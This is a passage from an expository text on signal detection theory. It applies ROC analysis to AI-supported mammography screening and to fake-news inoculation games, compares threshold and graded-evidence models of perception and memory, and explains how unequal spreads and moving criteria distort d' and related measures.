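An ROC curve does not show how common signals are, which is often its most important omission in practice. In a hypothetical example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist screening for breast cancer with a strict threshold detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women. With a more lenient threshold, the radiologist detects 95% and wrongly flags 50%. Swets and colleagues leave the reader to judge whether both points lie on one curve. They very nearly do, since d' is 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second. The AUC is about 0.88.

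If 100 women out of 10,000 have cancer, the strict threshold finds 80 of them and raises 1,980 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the women it flags have cancer. The lenient threshold finds 15 more cancers but also raises 2,970 more false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the women it flags have cancer. If half of the women had cancer, 80% of those flagged by the strict threshold would have it, but the AUC would still be 0.88. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within one group of women, so the rates and the area stay the same even when one group vastly outnumbers the other.

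### Reading mammograms with AI

A recent screening trial shows how much can depend on the false-alarm rate. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported the results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. ("Sensitivity" in the title has its medical meaning, the hit rate.)

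Those two figures alone could reflect nothing more than a greater readiness to call women back for further tests. A criterion 0.22 lower would be enough to raise the hit rate from 73.8% to 80.5% with no improvement in discrimination. It would also raise the false-alarm rate, for example from 2% to 3.3%. But the trial found no more false alarms with AI. One point lay above the other on the ROC graph, so they can't belong to the same curve. If the false-alarm rates were equal, they cancel out of the comparison:

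rise in d' = z(0.805) − z(0.738) = 0.86 − 0.64 = 0.22

This calculation assumes equal spreads, which is often untrue of medical images. Even without that assumption, the AI-supported readings separated cancer from healthy tissue better at that false-alarm rate. The gain did not require more work, since interim results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

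The size of the gain is less certain, because nobody knows which women had cancer. Swets and colleagues note that in medicine a tissue sample usually confirms positive cases, while confirming negative ones often takes years of follow-up without symptoms. They also warn that the system being tested should not influence the record of who is ill. Some influence is hard to avoid in a screening trial, because a cancer is counted only if screening finds it or it is discovered later.

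The Swedish figures imply that, for every 100 known cancers in the comparison group, AI-supported screening found about 21 more cancers in an equal number of women, while only about three fewer emerged between screenings. In the comparison group, about 74 of the 100 were found by screening and 26 emerged later. With AI, about 23 emerged later, a 12% drop that could have been due to chance. For the hit rate to be 80.5%, screening with AI must have found about 95.

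The women were randomly assigned to the groups, so the comparison group probably had a similar number of cancers, about 118, including about 18 that remained undiagnosed. Counting those 18 as misses would lower the group's hit rate to 62% and raise the gain in d' to about 0.5. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and a doctor may not want to count those as signals. Longer follow-up would help show how many were harmful.

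### Games against fake news

Researchers have used the ROC curve to question the apparent success of games designed to help people resist fake news. In *Bad News*, a free browser game, the player builds a following by spreading misinformation and learns six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Its designers compare it to a vaccine, in that a weakened dose of misinformation should help people resist the real thing. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19.

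Researchers usually test such games by asking people to rate headlines from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable) before and after playing. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on ratings of fake headlines. But players could rate fake headlines lower either because they had learned to recognise them or because they had come to distrust headlines in general.

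In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five papers on the two games. They treated each step of the rating scale as a criterion for calling a headline true. A true headline rated at or above that step counted as a hit, and a fake one counted as a false alarm. They measured discrimination by AUC, and response bias by an index that runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people call more headlines false. In the data from Basol and colleagues, players' AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change well within chance, while their bias index rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The control group's AUC went from 0.70 to 0.71, and its bias index from 0.03 to 0.07. In another experiment, players' AUC was 0.88 before and after playing, while their bias index rose from −0.16 to 0.14.

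A few results were better for the games. Among 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the test contained only two true headlines, both about widely reported events, which people already rated near the top of the scale. Growing scepticism could hardly affect ratings of headlines that people knew to be true, so it would mainly lower ratings of the three fakes, which the researchers had made up. In a study of *Go Viral!*, players' AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but the control group's also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86.

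Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that comparing the average ratings of true and fake headlines does not solve the problem. The average rating on a seven-point scale is 1 plus the share of headlines rated 2 or higher, the share rated 3 or higher, and so on up to 7. The gap between the two averages is therefore the sum of six differences between a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and each difference depends on the criterion. With a d' of 2, for example, the difference is 48 percentage points when c is −1 and 68 when c is 0. People who start out too trusting and become more sceptical will thus seem to have become better at discriminating, even if they have not.

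Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who work on these interventions, replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias. But in the same year, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analyzed 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation made people stricter without improving their discrimination, and that only financial incentives improved discrimination without changing the criterion.

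In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford thinks the 33-experiment result is a reason to take inoculation more seriously, but not a decisive one, because all the data came from the proponents' own research group. If the group's studies share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, combining more of them will not remove it. Stafford also cites a 2024 study by an independent team that collected its own data and found that inoculation increased scepticism but did not improve discrimination.

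The choice of headlines seems to matter. One of the strongest results in favour of *Bad News* came from 1,002 people in India, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. The study could have missed a small effect, and the headlines were older by then.

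Seabrooke and colleagues also list 14 earlier experiments on *Bad News*. Six found a statistically significant improvement in AUC in at least one condition, though the effects were all below 0.2 standard deviations except in the Indian study. Of the 12 that measured bias, ten found a shift towards calling headlines false. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports one of the 14. Adding exercises with feedback gave a very small gain in AUC (0.06) and a smaller shift towards scepticism than the game alone.

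For *Bad News* on its own, then, the evidence for greater scepticism is stronger than the evidence for better discrimination. The scepticism could do harm outside the laboratory because most people see far more true news than false, so most of the stories they newly doubt would be true. We cannot tell from the bias index why people became more sceptical. They may have demanded stronger evidence before believing a headline, or the game may have made every headline seem less credible.

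The tests are also too small to measure any one person's discrimination well. With two true and six fake headlines, a participant's AUC depends on only 12 true-fake pairs, and each true headline appears in half of them. Seabrooke and colleagues recommend using many more headlines and adding a control group that sees the same material in a game but gets no training in spotting fakes.

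## Do observers have a fixed threshold?

When psychologists corrected hit rates for guessing, they relied on the high-threshold model, in which a stimulus that falls short of the sensory threshold leaves no trace. "High" means that noise alone never reaches the threshold, so every false alarm is a guess. Let p be the share of signal trials on which the signal crosses the threshold, and g the share of all other trials on which the observer guesses "yes". Then:

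false-alarm rate = g

hit rate = p + (1 − p)g

The observer can guess more or less often, but p depends only on the stimulus and the senses. Since g equals the false-alarm rate, the second equation becomes:

hit rate = p + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

This is a straight line on the ROC graph, from a height of p on the vertical axis to the top right corner. Participant A in the face test had a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which gives a p of 0.81. The two theories agree about A at that point and disagree about what would happen if A became more or less willing to say "yes":

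| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, high-threshold model | Hit rate, signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% | 50% |
| 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |

According to the high-threshold model, A could become very cautious and lose almost nothing, because caution would remove only guesses. But signal detection theory predicts that A would also lose many correct recognitions based on weak evidence.

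The model also predicts how observers will do in tasks with several alternatives. Suppose a flash comes in one of four time intervals and the observer picks the wrong one. If the flash had crossed the threshold, the observer would have picked the right interval, so nothing crossed it. A second choice among the remaining three intervals is then a guess and should be right one time in three, however good the observer's eyesight is. If evidence comes in degrees, the flash will often have produced the second-strongest evidence, so second choices should be right more often than that.

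### The Michigan experiments

In the experiments that Tanner and Swets reported in 1954, false alarms became more common when flashes of light were frequent or when hits paid well. The high-threshold model can account for that, because an observer with more to gain from "yes" may guess "yes" more often. But it cannot account for a change in p, because after the correction for guessing, the estimate of what the observer really saw should be the same at every false-alarm rate.

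According to signal detection theory, the correction should not remove the effect of response bias. Applied to the right-hand column of the table, it gives 49%, 81% and 96%, although the observer's sensitivity is the same in all three rows. An observer with a lower criterion reports more weak signals as well as more noise, and the extra hits raise the corrected score. Tanner and Swets found that thresholds were lower when observers gave more false alarms, even after the correction.

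Mice show the same effect. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* (2024) examines how mice detect very dim flashes, which at threshold activate about one in a thousand of the eye's rod cells. Thresholds calculated from the high-threshold model fell as the false-alarm rate rose (correlation −0.88), even though the calculation corrected for guessing. A biologist using this method to compare two strains of mice could therefore mistake a difference in willingness to respond for a difference in eyesight.

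ROC curves also provided evidence against the high-threshold model. According to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, ROCs from visual experiments usually curve as signal detection theory predicts and hardly ever form the straight line that the high-threshold model predicts. The paper says this contrast persuaded generations of researchers.

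Swets, Tanner and Birdsall carried out the four-interval test and published it in 1961. *Contrast discrimination* recounts that observers named the interval most likely to have contained the flash and then their second choice. Second choices were right more than one time in three, which the high-threshold model rules out, but less often than the simplest version of signal detection theory predicts. The researchers got a better fit by assuming that stronger signals also vary more. They let the signal's standard deviation grow by a quarter of a unit for every unit by which its average exceeded the noise's.

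The size of this adjustment is easiest to see for an observer whose first choices are right a little over half the time:

| Model | First choice right | Second choice right after an error |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold, p = 0.4 | 55% | 33% |
| Equal spreads, d' = 1 | 55% | 55% |
| Signal spread 1.25 times the noise spread | 54% | 47% |

First choices alone barely distinguish threshold models from signal detection models. Second choices help because they provide some information about the observer's evidence on trials where the first choice was wrong. A threshold model must assume that the observer had no evidence on those trials.

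### Second choices in touch, vision and reading

*A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* found the same result for touch. Six people chose among three alternatives when the stimulus was just strong enough for them to detect. After errors, their second choices were right 536 times out of 932 (58%), compared with about 466 expected from guessing. All six were above chance. The 1961 assumption about growing spread fitted the data well.

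Results in vision are less consistent. For *Contrast discrimination*, Joshua Solomon simultaneously flashed four striped patches at the corners of a square and asked observers to choose the two most likely to have the highest contrast. With very faint targets, two of the three observers closely matched the 1961 results. Their best-fitting rates of growth in spread were between 0.26 and 0.28, compared with the original 0.25. The second choices of the third observer, Solomon himself, were consistent with a threshold that noise never crossed. Earlier attempts to repeat the 1961 experiment also had mixed results. In one, second choices beat chance for only one of three observers.

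Solomon considered whether he had made his second choices at random, without using what he had seen, which would produce threshold-like data from graded evidence. When all four patches were clearly visible, so that a detection threshold could play no part, his second choices were much like everyone else's. He could not determine why they differed for faint patches. The test assumes that observers use their remaining evidence for the second choice, so it cannot distinguish those who ignore that evidence from those who have none.

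A reading task gave the high-threshold model better support. In *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, Yellott and Curnow (1967) showed four people a grid of 16 letters for 3 to 7 milliseconds. One letter was S, T or U, and the rest were other consonants. Participants said which of the three had appeared and, if wrong, chose between the remaining two. The four participants' second choices were right 53%, 53%, 54% and 51% of the time, and none of these rates differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. Yellott and Curnow concluded that recognition in this task could be all or none.

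Their data are consistent with a little partial information. All four rates are above 50%, and the participants made roughly 2,400 errors in total, so an average near 53% is unlikely to be luck. But it is well below the roughly 60% that signal detection theory with equal spreads would predict from their first choices. A plausible reason is that participants take in only some of the 16 letters before the image disappears. A participant who never got to the critical letter has no evidence about it, even if perception of each letter is graded. *The psychophysics of visual search* describes high-threshold theory as largely discredited for simple detection but still in use for visual search, where observers look for a target among other items, much as they did here.

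### Weak signals that seem to disappear

Even in simple detection, faint signals can be harder to detect than a simple model of noise predicts, and this can look like a threshold. Tanner, in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, traced part of the effect to uncertainty about the signal. A person listening for a faint tone has to remember its pitch, when it starts and how long it lasts. A listener who is unsure of these must listen for many possible signals at once, which makes it more likely that noise will resemble one of them. This affects weak tones most, because noise can easily produce a stronger match to one of the other possible signals than a weak tone does to its own. Weak tones also do little to remind the listener what to listen for.

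Tanner's group tested this by removing the need for memory. In every listening interval, they played a loud burst of tone that matched the signal in frequency, phase, starting time and duration. The listener only had to say whether the signal had been added to it. Performance then rose linearly with signal strength, instead of staying low for weak signals and climbing steeply for stronger ones. Reminding listeners of the signal's properties would not have removed a fixed threshold in the ear.

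Recordings from cats suggest something similar about the eye. The physiologist R. Fitzhugh counted nerve impulses after flashes of different intensities and calculated a d' for each intensity from the counts. d' was roughly proportional to intensity. In the Michigan experiments on people, d' grew at least as fast as the square of intensity. Tanner suggested that the difference might arise in the brain rather than the retina, from uncertainty about when and where the flash would come.

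Uncertainty is therefore an alternative to the explanation that Swets, Tanner and Birdsall gave for their observers' second choices. Solomon reports that a model with uncertainty fits their data without the assumption that stronger signals vary more. Tanner had warned that infinitely many models would fit any finite set of data, and that later results "may eliminate this model, but will never confirm it."

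### Thresholds that noise can cross

The second-choice experiments are evidence against a threshold that noise never crosses. In 1963, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a low-threshold model, in which noise sometimes crosses the threshold. The observer is still in one of two states on each trial, "detect" or "no detect". The detect state occurs on a proportion p of signal trials and a smaller proportion q of noise trials.

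The observer cannot tell which detect states came from noise, and so has to decide how to respond to them. A cautious observer says "yes" on only a share t of detect states and never otherwise:

false-alarm rate = tq, hit rate = tp

As t rises from 0 to 1, these points form a straight line from the bottom left corner of the ROC graph to the point (q, p). A more willing observer says "yes" to every detect state and also on a share u of the others:

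false-alarm rate = q + u(1 − q), hit rate = p + u(1 − p)

These points form a second straight line, from (q, p) to the top right corner, so the whole ROC is two straight lines that meet at (q, p). A researcher with three or four scattered points could easily draw a smooth curve through them. Under the model, second choices can also beat chance, because noise may have crossed the threshold in one interval and the signal in another, leaving the observer to pick between them.

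Swets, Tanner and Birdsall devised a hybrid with the same name, in which sensations vary by degree above the threshold and are indistinguishable below it. They argued that it could account for their second-choice data. Solomon's earlier analysis supported this, although the hybrid fitted slightly less well than models with uncertainty or growing variance. The 1961 data therefore do not rule out every kind of threshold. However, under both low-threshold models, an honest report of a sensation does not prove that a stimulus was there, as it did under the classical threshold, and that proof was what made the classical threshold useful.

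Memory researchers more often use the two-high-threshold model. Here an old item either crosses a threshold for recognition, on a share D of trials, or leaves the person to guess. A new item can likewise cross a threshold of its own, which makes the person certain that it was not on the list. You might be sure you had not studied a photograph of your sister, for instance, because you would have remembered it. If both thresholds work equally often:

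hit rate = D + (1 − D)g

false-alarm rate = (1 − D)g

Subtracting the second from the first gives D as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the two participants in the face test, D is 68% for A and 48% for B, so under this model A clearly has the better memory. Under the original high-threshold model B was ahead, 96% to 81%, and under signal detection theory the two are equal. When the test has as many old faces as new ones, ranking people by D gives the same order as ranking them by percent correct. Psychologists who use percent correct to compare the memories of people with different response biases are in effect relying on this model, usually without saying so.

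### Ratings and yes/no answers

The two-high-threshold model also predicts a straight ROC, though with a different slope and end point. By the mid-1960s psychologists had found that ROCs for recognition memory were curved, and many concluded that threshold models of memory were wrong. In 2009 Arndt Bröder and Julia Schütz objected that most of the curves came from confidence ratings, which can produce a curved ROC even when memory is all or none.

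The rating example used earlier to build an ROC shows how. The participant's ratings of the 100 old faces look like graded memory. But suppose the participant truly recognised 68 of the faces and had no memory of the other 32. People differ in how freely they use the ends of a scale, and this one rated 48 of the recognised faces as "sure" and 20 as only "probably old". The 32 guesses were spread over the four ratings as 2, 14, 14 and 2:

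| Rating | Recognised | Guessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure it is old | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Probably old | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Probably new | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Sure it is new | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The totals match the original ratings exactly. A mirror image of the same account reproduces the ratings of the new faces, so the account reproduces the whole curved ROC. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the participant's memory was graded or only their use of the scale was.

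Bröder and Schütz therefore wanted ROCs based on yes/no answers, with the experimenter varying the response bias. In this task a recognised face should always get a "yes", so there is no rating scale to distort the result. They varied the percentage of old items in two of their experiments, according to R Documentation's *recogROC*. They concluded that rejecting the two-high-threshold model had been premature.

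In 2012, Chad Dube and Caren Rotello replied with ROCs made from yes/no answers under different biases, as Bröder and Schütz had asked. The ROCs were curved in both perception and memory. This curvature is harder to explain with a threshold model, because a rating scale cannot have caused it.

The dispute has been hard to settle because the two models make similar predictions over much of the graph. For A's results, the straight line of the two-high-threshold model stays within about two percentage points of the signal detection curve at false-alarm rates between 10% and 25%, while chance alone would often move a hit rate by four points with 100 old faces in each condition. The predictions differ more at the extremes, where a false-alarm rate of 5%, for example, gives a hit rate of 73% on the line and 64% on the curve. But the points that an experimenter gets by changing the incentives may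 all fall in the middle of the graph.

Curved yes/no ROCs do not rule out Luce's model either, because it predicts an ROC made of two straight segments with different slopes, which also departs from a single straight line. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the debate over recognition memory had dealt only with high thresholds, and set out to test a low-threshold model.

Some researchers have looked for answers that a threshold should make impossible. In *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner*, 16 people tried to remember whether shapes had appeared on the left or the right, and they were sometimes "very sure" of the wrong side. Under the two-high-threshold model, wrong answers come only from guesses, so nobody should be very sure of one, and the paper treats these errors as evidence against the model. This inference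 is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people who guess will say they are guessing. The participant in the table above was "sure" about two wrong guesses. The two-high-threshold model also fitted the ROC far worse than the signal detection model did, but neither fitted it adequately.

Other kinds of memory test have not clearly favored either model. In *Signal detection and threshold models of source memory*, Schütz and Bröder compared the two in five experiments on source memory, or memory for where or from whom someone learned something. They judged the models equally valid as measuring tools because changes in response bias showed up in the bias parameters of each. A researcher who wants only to separate memory from bias in such data may be able to use either model, provided the comparison doesn't depend on small differences.

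### Testing graded evidence without bell curves

Most of these comparisons are between fully specified models, so a poor fit may mean only that the evidence does not follow a bell curve. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) instead derived conditions that must hold if the theory's basic assumptions are true, and tested each condition with a memory experiment.

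The first assumption is that every item evokes a value on a single scale and that people choose or rank items by these values, so adding another face to a line-up can never make people more likely to pick a face that was already there. The second assumption is that different items' values are independent. The third is that stronger evidence always means better odds that an item is old, so the ROC never gets steeper from left to right. The fourth is that the ROC is lopsided, as it is when old items vary more than new ones, and the fifth is that there is no threshold.

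These assumptions tie together tasks that researchers usually analyse separately. Suppose a person has to find the one old face among several new ones, and later has to rank four faces by how likely they are to be old. The share of trials on which the old face should come second in the ranking is:

3 × (accuracy with three faces − accuracy with four faces)

Accuracy with three faces is the chance that the old face beats two particular new ones, and accuracy with four is the chance that it also beats a third. The difference between them is the chance that the old face beats the first two but loses to the third. Any of the three new faces could be the one that beats it, so the difference is multiplied by three. If accuracy is 63.4% with three faces and 55.2% with four, the old face should come second on 24.6% of trials. This calculation assumes only that the new faces are interchangeable and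 that the evidence a face evokes does not depend on how many others are present, so it holds whether or not the evidence follows a bell curve.

A high-threshold observer would also satisfy this equation, but with different numbers. An observer who recognises 40% of old faces and otherwise guesses is right 60% of the time with three faces and 55% with four, so the old face should rank second on 15% of four-face trials. Rankings can test the assumptions the theories share as well as the one on which they differ. Kellen and colleagues also used the link between the tasks to reconstruct yes/no ROCs by a new method. They concluded that their results gave signal detection models of recognition memory a strong empirical foundation.

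This is better evidence for graded memory than another curved ROC would be, though it may not apply to every way people use their memories. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* cites experiments in which people ranked words and faces as if their evidence were continuous, and others in which the evidence behind old/new and forced-choice judgments with confidence ratings seemed all-or-none. People may have graded evidence in both cases but use the gradations only when a task requires them to compare items. Yes/no answers would then reveal less about memory than rankings do, even when the same person gives both on the same day.

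## What happens when the assumptions fail?

A d' calculated from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate is correct only if all of the following are true:

- The evidence follows a normal distribution on noise trials and another on signal trials.
- Both distributions have the same spread.
- The observer bases the answer on a single evidence variable.
- The criterion stays in one place.
- The trials and people that the researcher pools are alike.

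A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to show that any of these assumptions is false. Some failures make d' too low in every condition, which may have little effect on comparisons between conditions. Others make d' depend on the criterion, so a change in response bias looks like a change in sensitivity.

### Unequal spreads

Suppose the evidence on noise trials has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence on signal trials has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The slope of the z-ROC is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is about average for recognition memory. The table shows what happens when the observer moves the criterion and nothing else changes. (A' and d_a are other measures of sensitivity, explained below.)

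| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Percent correct | d' | A' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 95% | 63% | 1.1 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 69% | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 16% | 66% | 75% | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2% | 34% | 66% | 1.6 | 0.82 | 1.33 |

The calculated d' rises by almost half, although the observer discriminates no better. For a criterion at x, z(F) is −x and z(H) is (1.5 − x)/1.25, so:

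d' = (1.5 − x)/1.25 + x = 1.2 + 0.2x

With equal spreads, x would cancel out. Here every step of one unit towards a stricter criterion adds 0.2 to d'.

The measure d_a solves this by dividing the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations (the square root of their mean square). That average is 1.13 in this example, and 1.5/1.13 is 1.33. A researcher who knows the slope s of the z-ROC can calculate d_a from any point on the curve:

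d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

With s at 0.8, the bracket becomes 1.2 − 0.8x + 0.8x, which equals 1.2. The square root is 1.104, so d_a is 1.33 wherever the criterion lies. The area under the ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.83 here. If the spreads are equal, s is 1 and d_a equals d'.

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to estimate the slope s. Using 0.8 for everyone is risky because slopes vary between people, from about 0.5 to above 1. If someone's true slope is 0.5, a d_a calculated with 0.8 changes by 0.33 for each unit that the criterion moves, which is a larger error than the one in d' above.

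Whether the spreads appear unequal depends partly on the distribution shape that the researcher assumes. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, Kornbrot (2005) analysed judgments of line length and found that one standard deviation was on average 0.79 of the other with normal distributions, but 0.99 with logistic distributions, which are also bell-shaped but have heavier tails. A slope below 1 can also arise if the signal trials are a mixture, for example because a participant's attention lapsed during study and some old words left no memory.

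### False findings of a difference

Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da* (2024), simulated memory experiments to measure how often a change in response criterion would mislead researchers into finding a difference in sensitivity. Each simulated participant took the test under a lenient criterion and a strict one. The evidence was identical in both conditions, so any difference in sensitivity was false, and a standard significance test should detect one in only about 5% of experiments. They ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings.

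When the spreads were equal, d' produced false findings at the expected rate of about 5%. When the spreads were unequal, with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, it produced a false finding in every experiment if the criteria were at least 0.5 standard deviations apart, and in at least 98% of experiments if they were 0.3 apart. Rotello, Masson and Verde had obtained similar results in 2008 from simulations of d', percent correct and several other measures.

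Larger experiments make the problem worse. In the example above, moving the criterion by half a unit changes d' by 0.1. A small experiment will often miss a difference of this size, but a large one will almost always detect it. The change in d' is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that memory has changed. Repeating the experiment would not expose this mistake, because the same shift in criterion would change d' again.

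The rates are probably higher than in real experiments of the same size. Each simulated participant had the same evidence in both conditions, so there was little random variation to hide a small difference. Real participants see different items in each condition, and their attention varies. The artefact would still be there, but detecting it would take more data.

For d_a, Levi and colleagues simulated confidence ratings on a six-point scale and estimated each participant's slope from them. With normal distributions, the rate of false findings stayed near 5% in most cases, but it rose to about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, because so few trials give a poor estimate of the slope. d_a also did badly with rectangular distributions, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely.

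Simulated data follow whatever distribution the programmer chooses, so in a second paper with the same title, Levi and colleagues tested the measures on people. All participants studied under the same conditions, but at test the experimenters changed response bias by implying that old items were common or rare. Over many repetitions of the experiment, d_a produced false findings about 5% of the time, while d', A' and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate all produced them more often. This is better evidence than the simulations, though it comes from one kind of memory test. It also assumes that people's expectations changed their criterion but not their evidence from memory, which some psychologists dispute.

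### Percent correct and A'

Percent correct is a simpler score, but it also depends on assumptions because it implicitly relies on the two-high-threshold model. Graded evidence can produce the same scores as that model if both distributions are rectangles of equal width. When the criterion moves through the region where the rectangles overlap, hits and false alarms rise by equal amounts, so percent correct stays the same. With bell curves, percent correct changes as the criterion moves. In the table above, it rises from 63% to 75% and then falls to 66%. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate relies on the same model, and in Levi and colleagues' simulations it kept to the 5% rate only when the distributions were rectangular.

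A', which Pollack and Norman introduced in 1964, was supposed to need no assumption about the distributions. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point. If the curve never gets steeper from left to right, one point limits where the rest of it can go. A' is the average of the largest and smallest areas that those limits allow:

A' = 1 − ¼ × [F/H + (1 − H)/(1 − F)]

But the true area need not lie halfway between the limits. Later work showed that averaging the limits is equivalent to assuming rectangular or logistic distributions, depending on how sensitive the observer is. In the table, the true area is 0.83 throughout, but A' varies from 0.77 to 0.84.

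Kornbrot nevertheless recommends A'. In the line-length data, A' changed by a smaller percentage across confidence levels than d' or its equivalent for logistic distributions. Kornbrot acknowledges that this may be because A' normally lies between 0.5 and 1, while the other two have no upper limit. The table suggests that the range does account for much of the difference. A' varies by only 8%, but areas of 0.77 and 0.84 correspond to d' values of about 1.1 and 1.4. Someone who converted A' into d' would find a substantial change in sensitivity even though sensitivity had not changed.

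Eyewitness memory researchers have used another simple score, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. By this measure, witnesses who saw the faces in a police line-up one at a time seemed better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones than witnesses who saw them together. However, the ratio depends heavily on the criterion. An observer with a d' of 2 has a ratio of about 5 when c is 0 and about 22 when c is 1. A procedure that merely makes witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone will therefore score higher. Levi and colleagues cite the supposed advantage of one-at-a-time line-ups as an example of confusing sensitivity with bias.

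### More than one kind of evidence

A single evidence variable may be too simple to describe what an observer perceives. Ashby and Soto, in *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory*, describe a more general version of the theory in which each percept is a point in a space with several dimensions. The observer divides this space into regions and gives a different answer for each.

A radiologist might judge a spot on a scan by its size and its brightness. Suppose the two kinds of evidence are independent and each has a d' of 1. A radiologist who gives them equal weight achieves a d' of √2, or about 1.41, while one who ignores brightness achieves 1, even if both perceive exactly the same things. The standard analysis would show a difference in sensitivity, which an employer might mistake for a difference in eyesight when the second radiologist only needs to learn to use brightness.

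### Criteria that move

An unstable criterion lowers measured sensitivity. If two people both have a d' of 2, but one is strict (c = 1) and the other is lenient (c = −1), their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate is 26%, which give a d' of only 1.28. The same thing happens if one person is strict for the first half of a test and lenient for the second. Calculating d' separately for each person or half and then averaging gives the right answer, but only if the researcher knows where the criterion changed.

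It may also vary unpredictably from trial to trial. Participants have to remember where they set it, and they may not remember exactly. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, extended the theory to allow for this. An observer says "yes" when the evidence minus the criterion is above zero. If the evidence has a variance of 1 and the criterion has an independent variance of σc², the difference has a variance of 1 + σc². With equal spreads, the measured value is therefore:

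measured d' = true d' / √(1 + σc²)

If the criterion varies as much as the evidence does, someone with a true d' of 2 will appear to have a d' of 1.41. When the signal and noise distributions have equal spreads, a noisy criterion produces the same ROC curve as noisier evidence. The curve therefore can't be used to distinguish someone with a good memory and an erratic criterion from someone with a weaker memory and a steady criterion.

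When the spreads are unequal, criterion noise also moves the slope of the z-ROC closer to 1, because it adds the same variance to both distributions. In the earlier example, a criterion with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the slope from 0.8 to 0.88 and reduce d_a from 1.33 to 0.99, since d_a corrects for unequal spreads but not for criterion noise.

There is indirect evidence that criteria move. In experiments going back more than half a century, people have given longer runs of the same answer than they would if each answer were independent of the last. But fluctuating attention could also cause such runs by changing the evidence on which people base their answers.

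Benjamin and colleagues looked for a task that would change the noise in the evidence without changing the noise in the criterion. Nineteen students studied a long list of words and were then tested on sets of one, two or four words. The words in a set were either all old or all new, and the student made one judgment about the set. Averaging the evidence from four words should cut its variance to a quarter. But the student uses the criterion only once per set, so any noise in the criterion should stay the same.

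If the criterion were perfectly steady, d_a should grow with the square root of the number of words:

| Words in the set | Expected d_a with a steady criterion | Measured d_a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.10 |

Criterion noise would produce this shortfall. A model that included it fit best for 16 of the 19 students, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. The students might also have fallen short because they did not read all four words carefully. Benjamin and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation, because a model in which students judged each word separately and said "old" if any one passed the criterion did not fit best for any student.

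### Do observers shift their criterion at all?

The analysis so far assumes that people respond to incentives by moving a criterion. In 1999 the psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan argued instead that making signals more common or more valuable changes the distributions of the evidence and leaves the observer's decision rule the same.

Balakrishnan's argument relies on the least confident answers. Suppose an observer has a d' of 2 and signals occur on three-quarters of trials. The best criterion is then −0.55, so the observer should say "yes" when the evidence is between −0.55 and 0, even though such evidence occurs on 17% of noise trials and only 10% of signal trials. These "yes" answers should be the least confident, because the evidence for them is close to the criterion. If the criterion has moved, observers should therefore give their least confident "yes" answers at a higher rate on noise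 trials than on signal trials. Balakrishnan devised an index, Ω, to count such answers and found hardly any.

Kornbrot reanalysed data that Balakrishnan had put online. Four people had judged whether a line was the shorter or the longer of two possible lengths and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Each began with a neutral condition. Then, for two of them, the longer line became three times as common as the shorter one. For the other two, the rewards and penalties on trials with the longer line became three times as large.

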